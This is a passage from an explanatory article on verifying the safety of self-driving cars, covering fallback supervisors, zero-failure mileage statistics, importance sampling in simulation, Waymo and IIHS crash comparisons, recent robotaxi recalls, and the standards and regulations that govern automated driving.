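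Stopping isn't always safe either. A fallback can end with the car standing in the fast lane, on a level crossing or in front of a fire engine. TUM's software also evaluates accelerating out of danger, while Perception Simplex can only brake. Each manoeuvre added to a fallback must also be verified, and the supervisor gradually loses the simplicity that made it provable.

The supervisor also has to judge whether it can still avoid a collision. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022) warn in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* that a car may prepare for a crash instead of avoiding it if it wrongly decides that the crash is unavoidable. They also warn that recognising an unavoidable crash too late leaves the car less time to reduce the harm.

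### Road users who break the rules

If the law requires a pedestrian to wait for cars outside a crosswalk, a verifier that allows only for lawful movements may rule out her stepping into the road and approve passing her at full speed. To protect someone like the woman in Tempe, engineers have to leave that rule out of the verifier's assumptions, which causes the needless braking calculated above.

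Leaving out a rule makes the sets larger, so the car drives more cautiously but stays safe. Adding a rule that people don't follow, or translating a rule wrongly into logic, makes the sets too small, and the check may then approve a dangerous plan. Manas and colleagues note that encoding a whole traffic code is so laborious that researchers usually start with a subset, such as motorway rules.

A supervisor can also stop assuming that a road user will follow the rules once that person has broken one. In Tempe, Uber's software had placed the woman in the neighbouring lane while the car was still about twice its stopping distance away. A verifier that allowed for any movement by a slow object in the middle of a road would have had time to act.

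Sometimes the violation comes too late for the supervisor to prevent a collision. Suppose two cars approach each other, each at 10 m/s, and the oncoming one crosses the centre line when it is 20 m away. If the oncoming car doesn't brake, they collide about one second later. The supervisor needs half a second to react, so its own car has only about half a second to brake and is still travelling at 7.3 m/s at impact.

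## What can simulation and road miles show, and what do regulators accept?

A proof about a supervisor does not establish some numbers, such as how often its sensors and the driving network miss the same pedestrian. Engineers have to measure these, and for an end-to-end network they have to measure almost everything. The failures that matter most are also the rarest, so measuring how often they happen takes a very large number of trials.

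### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a car has met n pedestrians and hit none of them. If it hits each one with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of n clean encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. We can rule out any p that would make such a record less than 5% likely. With 95% confidence, therefore,

(1 − p)ⁿ ≥ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≥ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

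p ≤ 3/n.

To show that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters, engineers need about 30,000 encounters without a failure, because the upper bound on the failure rate after n such encounters is about 3/n. The same rule gives the 1% bound on violations in Kim and colleagues' parking experiment, which had 288 runs without a violation. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the engineers would then need about 47,000 encounters.

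The rule also applies to miles. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, estimates in *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* that 36,640 people died on US roads that year, or 1.10 for every 100 million vehicle miles. A fleet must drive about 272 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles for the first quarter of 2026, which would raise the requirement to 303 million miles, but a single winter quarter is a poor guide to a full year.

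Even a much safer car could easily fail this test. A fleet whose true death rate was half the human rate would have only a 22% chance of driving 272 million miles without a death, and one with a fifth of the human rate would have a 55% chance. A longer test that allows some deaths is fairer. With three deaths in 705 million miles, the upper bound is still 1.10 per 100 million miles, and a fleet with a fifth of the human rate would have a 93% chance of passing.

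### RAND's argument and today's fleets

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the US research organisation RAND, made this argument about self-driving cars. Using the death rate at the time, 1.09 per 100 million miles, it calculated that 275 million failure-free miles would be needed, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. Paddock said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2016) that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, and that even 10 million wouldn't support statistical conclusions about safety. She and Kalra concluded that the industry needed other ways of testing and that regulations would have to adapt.

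The mileage is now achievable. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, about 200 times the 2016 record. Quartz (2026) put the total through March at over 220 million, so the fleet added roughly 50 million miles in the next three months.

This does not yet show that the cars kill fewer people than human drivers. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistical comparison of deaths, and it publishes no separate count of fatal crashes. Its figures imply three crashes with a serious injury or a death. The upper bound on the rate of fatal crashes would be 1.10 per 100 million miles if none of the three was fatal, which is the same as the US death rate, and 2.9 if all of them were.

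The miles also come from many versions of the software. Waymo pools them because dividing the data would weaken the statistics, and it relies on separate pre-release checks for each new version. If one version drove 50 million miles without a fatal crash, the zero-failure rule would only give an upper bound of 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles.

The national death rate is also an imprecise benchmark. It covers rural roads and freeways, while Waymo's figures cover city streets. It is measured in deaths per vehicle mile, while a fleet counts the crashes its vehicles are in. Waymo illustrates the mismatch with two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 vehicle miles, but each car was in a crash after 100 miles. Comparing the second rate with the first would make a fleet look twice as dangerous as it was.

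Measuring the death rate takes far longer than bounding it. The relative error of a count of N deaths is about 1.96/√N, so a 20% error requires about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that means 8.7 billion miles, or more than 40 years at Waymo's recent pace. Researchers therefore either study less severe crashes, which happen more often, or simulate dangerous situations.

### Searching for failures

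Simulating ordinary traffic has the same problem as driving on the road, because almost nothing happens in most of the miles. Engineers can instead describe the situations they want to test. A program in the Scenic programming language defines a family of scenes and how likely each one is. For the pedestrian scene, it might place her 15 to 40 m ahead and 1 to 3 m from the car's path, have her walk at 1 to 2 m/s, and have her step out at a random moment.

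VerifAI, a toolkit that works with Scenic, draws scenes from such a program, runs them in a simulator and scores each result against a rule, for example by the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian. In *falsification*, the tool uses the scores to choose the next scenes. If the car clears the pedestrian by 3 m in one scene and by 0.5 m in another, the tool tries more scenes like the second one until it finds a collision or runs out of time. Falsification doesn't need access to the network's parameters, so it can test a complete driving system. But a search that finds no collision doesn't prove that the system is safe, just as a failed attack doesn't prove that a network is robust.

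Engineers can also draw the scenes at random and apply the zero-failure rule. If 3,000 random scenes contain no collision, the collision rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Mitra and colleagues classify the guarantee from Scenic and VerifAI as statistical. Their survey lists uses of the tools in driving, aircraft taxiing, drones and indoor robots. The 0.1% limit applies only to scenes drawn with the program's probabilities. If a pedestrian steps out in half of the program's scenes but in very few real encounters, the limit may not hold on the street.

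### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* converts results from deliberately dangerous tests into a rate for ordinary traffic. Each test run x counts with the weight

w(x) = f(x)/g(x),

where f(x) is its probability in real traffic and g(x) its probability in the test. The estimated collision rate is the sum of the weights of all runs that ended in a collision, divided by the total number of runs.

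Suppose that a pedestrian steps out at the last moment in 1 of every 10,000 real encounters, and that the car hits one in ten of those pedestrians. The collision rate is then 1 in 100,000 encounters. Ordinary simulation would need about 10 million runs to produce 100 collisions, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%.

Suppose the pedestrian instead steps out in half of the test runs. Each run in which she steps out then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 2,000 runs, she steps out about 1,000 times and the car hits her about 100 times. The estimate is 100 × 0.0002/2,000, or 1 in 100,000, with about the same accuracy as before and 5,000 times fewer runs.

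The method saves this much only if the engineers make the right events more common. Suppose that in 1 of every 50,000 real encounters a child also runs out from behind a van, and the car always hits the child. The true collision rate is then 3 in 100,000. The engineers haven't thought of this case, and because they reserve half of the runs for the late step-out, it is half as common in their test as in real traffic. There is a 98% chance that 2,000 runs contain no such child, in which case the estimate stays at a third of the true rate. If one appears, that run has a weight of 2, and the estimate jumps to about 1 in 1,000, more than 30 times too high.

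A realistic scene with many vehicles has too many dangerous combinations to list by hand. To find them, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network on recorded driving to decide when a nearby vehicle should make a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in. Most moments of driving involve no danger, and the network learns nothing from them, so the researchers removed them from the training data and joined up the critical moments. They then corrected the crash rate by weighting, as in the example above.

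Researchers tested a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, surrounded by simulated vehicles. Their method needed between 1,000 and 100,000 times fewer miles than ordinary driving. If the same speed-up held for fatal crashes, 272 million miles of ordinary driving would shrink to between 2,700 and 272,000 miles.

### Errors that more runs cannot remove

The weights correct for how engineers chose the test scenes, but not for errors in the model of real traffic. In the pedestrian example, the estimated collision rate is proportional to the assumed 1 in 10,000. If people really step out three times as often, the true collision rate is three times the estimate, and more runs won't fix the error. To learn the real frequency to within 20%, engineers need about 100 recorded cases, or about a million real encounters. Observing 100 collisions would take ten times as many encounters,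 so importance sampling reduces the need for road data but doesn't eliminate it.

The one-in-ten chance of a hit depends on the simulated sensors. A rendered street may lack the glare, spray and dirty lenses that make a detector miss people. In the small racing car experiment, reflective surfaces caused this kind of difference between simulated and real sensor data. A simulator that draws each image's detection error independently has the same weakness as the error tables.

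Simulated people must also respond to the car, which people in a replayed recording can't do. A model of how people react avoids this problem, but engineers have to fit it to recordings, which contain few examples of how people respond to a car that drives differently from the cars around it.

A simulator can also make a car look worse than it is, as the coarse time steps did in Prebet and colleagues' highway tests. Engineers can look for such errors by comparing simulated and real rates of common events, such as hard braking. Even if those rates match, the simulated rates of rare events may be far off.

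### Waymo's own crash figures

Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. It takes its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, and human drivers' crashes from state records of crashes reported to the police. It adjusts the human rate to reflect where in each city its cars drive most. Over 271.3 million miles, it reports 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death.

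Smaller counts give less certain estimates. Waymo had about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024, a reduction with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 85%. It had three serious-injury crashes against an expected 58, which gives a wider interval of 85% to 99%. These intervals were calculated from the counts with the exact Poisson method, the standard one for rare events, treating the human rate as known. The following table breaks the injury crashes down by type.

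| Type of injury crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% (94–98%) |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% (36–58%) |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% (84–97%) |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% (90–100%) |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% (69–91%) |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% (74–94%) |
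| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% (37–73%) |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% (63–92%) |

These intervals account only for chance, not for errors in the human crash rate. Waymo adjusted that rate for unreported crashes by assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, which raises it by almost half. Without the adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The human rates for serious injuries and airbag deployments aren't adjusted, which probably makes Waymo's reductions look smaller than they are, because people are more likely than the company to leave a crash unreported.

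The human drivers in the comparison include drunk, tired and distracted ones. Waymo says it includes them because nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. The comparison therefore shows an improvement on present traffic, but not that the cars are safer than a careful driver. It also leaves out freeways, so it provides no evidence about the driving that California banned in November 2026.

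### Independent comparisons

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, published its own analysis, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), in July 2026. It started with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, and excluding those with no actual crash, a human driving or a car that was not on a public road left 736.

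The researchers judged from each crash's written description whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They did not rely on repair costs or towing, because a light knock can disable an automated car's expensive sensors. They counted 159 crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, none of them fatal. Waymo's cars were in 64 of these while driving without a human driver.

According to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*, Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Based on Waymo's 64 crashes, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 60% to 76%. The result depends on the researchers' judgement of each case. But human drivers would have had about 203 crashes over the same 50 million miles, so the researchers would have had to wrongly dismiss about 140 Waymo crashes to erase the difference.

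IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also gives an 81% reduction in injury crashes, close to Waymo's own 82%. Results varied by city. IIHS found 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's figure for San Francisco is a 90% reduction, but it covers injury crashes and a longer period. IIHS also compared the cars with drivers across the whole urban area, not street by street. If people crash more often in the dense districts where Waymo drives most, the IIHS method understates the improvement there.

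The judgements in the IIHS study are independent, but Waymo supplied the mileage data and the operators wrote the crash descriptions. Operators other than Waymo publish little or no mileage data, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compares the mix of crash types between automated driving systems (ADS) and human drivers, which doesn't require mileage. Jang used a language model to classify 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024, 576 of them involving cars with no human driver on board, and compared them with a national sample of police reports. Crashes in which a car turns across oncoming traffic made up 0.23 to 0.46 times as large a share of ADS crashes as of human drivers' crashes, depending on which crashes count as reportable. For single-vehicle crashes, the factor was 0.19 to 0.56. The language model's crash types agreed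 with the coded data in only 74% of the cases Jang could check. Correcting the errors widened the difference for single-vehicle crashes, but the federal data can't be used to measure how often the language model recognises a turn across traffic.

The mix of crashes shows who hits whom, though not how often the cars crash. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars ran into another vehicle about once for every eight times that another vehicle ran into them. The ratio was 0.121 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23), compared with 1 for human drivers. A supervisor that brakes for false alarms could produce such a low ratio by getting the car hit more often, but Teoh and colleagues' rates make that unlikely for Waymo as a whole. Per mile, other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human drivers, and Waymo's cars rear-ended others 91% less often than human drivers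 did.

Injury figures are also biased because over half of the driverless crashes involved an empty car, in which nobody could be hurt. Jang calculates that this explains about 42% of the gap in how often a crash causes an injury. Waymo's reply to this objection is that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with an airbag deployment fell by 82%, as much as injury crashes did. Empty cars are therefore unlikely to explain most of the reduction in injury crashes.

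Jang also found that crash descriptions often omit facts recorded elsewhere in the same report. The descriptions left out the injury in at least 7.5% of injury crashes and the airbag deployment in at least 17.9% of crashes that had one. A researcher who classifies crashes from the descriptions alone will therefore miss some reportable ones.

### Recalls and investigations

Low average crash rates don't rule out a systematic fault, and CBT News mentions several recent Waymo recalls. A robotaxi recall is usually a software update, and the company's filing describes the situation that the old software handled badly.

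In May 2025, Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled 270 vehicles after a collision in Las Vegas in which a robotaxi predicted that a car approaching from the side would keep moving, but the car stopped. A certificate against small input errors would not have helped, because the error was in the prediction, not in the car's measured position. A fast enough set-based check would have helped, because its reachable set includes both a car that keeps going and one that brakes. A conformal margin would have been wide enough only if enough of the calibration cases contained cars that stopped this way.

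In the same month, Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles because they could hit chains, gates and similar barriers. Proofs that a detector is robust around images of pedestrians and vehicles don't cover these objects. The lidar algorithm in Perception Simplex needs no labels and would find a solid gate, but its guarantee may not cover a chain. If neighbouring lasers are 0.3° apart, their beams are 5 cm apart at 10 m, and a thin chain can hang between them.

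Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Engineers can write the rule against this in temporal logic, and a software supervisor could enforce it. The supervisor would still need a neural network to recognise that a bus is letting children on or off, so a proof would cover how the car responds but not whether the network recognises the situation correctly.

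Teoh and colleagues also mention a Waymo car that struck a nine-year-old child in a school zone in 2026, causing minor injuries. The NTSB opened an investigation. By Waymo's account, the child ran out from behind a parked SUV, and the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child. A supervisor that assumed a child might run out from behind any parked vehicle would have prevented the collision by making the car crawl or stop beside each one. An operator could apply this rule near schools at the start and end of the school day without slowing the car everywhere else.

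### What standards ask for

Most industry standards for automated driving describe how a company should argue that its system is safe, but largely let it choose the evidence. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, as in the Tempe crash. It requires a developer to identify conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, test the known ones, and show that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. The developer sets the acceptance criterion, which could be a number of test miles derived from the zero-failure rule.

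ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds requirements for AI components in vehicles. It covers how developers specify what a network must do, choose and check the training data, test the network and monitor it in use, and it calls for a safety argument that combines the evidence. ISO can issue a publicly available specification (PAS) like this one faster than a full standard.

UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, focuses on the *safety case*, a structured argument that links each claim about the system to evidence. The standard lists hazards and topics that the argument must address and requires an independent assessment, but it doesn't set a pass mark for driving or require a particular technology. Waymo also uses a safety case, which it calls a formal way to explain why its system is safe enough. "Formal" here means structured and documented, not mathematically proven.

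All three standards allow formal proofs as evidence, but none requires one for a driving network. A developer who used a proof would also have to support every assumption behind it. For a perception contract, the developer would need evidence that the detector's errors stay within the contract in the weather and on the streets where the car operates.

### What governments ask for

Under the UN rules, which Japan and the countries of the European Union apply, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. Its requirement for vehicles that cut in is unusually precise. In its original version, the system must avoid a collision if the time to collision, measured when the other vehicle is 0.3 m over the lane marking, exceeds

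v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the difference in speed in m/s. The formula corresponds to a reaction time of 0.35 s followed by braking at 6 m/s². If the car is 10 m/s faster, the limit is 1.18 s, or a gap of 11.8 m. The other vehicle's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 s.

A theorem prover could handle this condition as easily as it handles RSS, but the regulation relies on an audit of the manufacturer's safety documents and on tests on tracks and public roads. The UN forum for vehicle rules scheduled a broader regulation on automated driving systems for adoption in 2026. The draft combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety management with a safety case, tests and monitoring after sale.

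The United States has no approval of this kind. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which mostly cover equipment and crash protection and don't test how well software drives. NHTSA can investigate vehicles already on the road and require a recall if it finds a safety defect. States can also require permits, as California does.

Since 2021, NHTSA has also required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Until June 2025, this included almost any physical contact. An amendment then raised the thresholds closer to those for police reports. Companies don't have to report how many miles they drive. Teoh and colleagues read crash descriptions individually, which they consider unsustainable as fleets grow. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.
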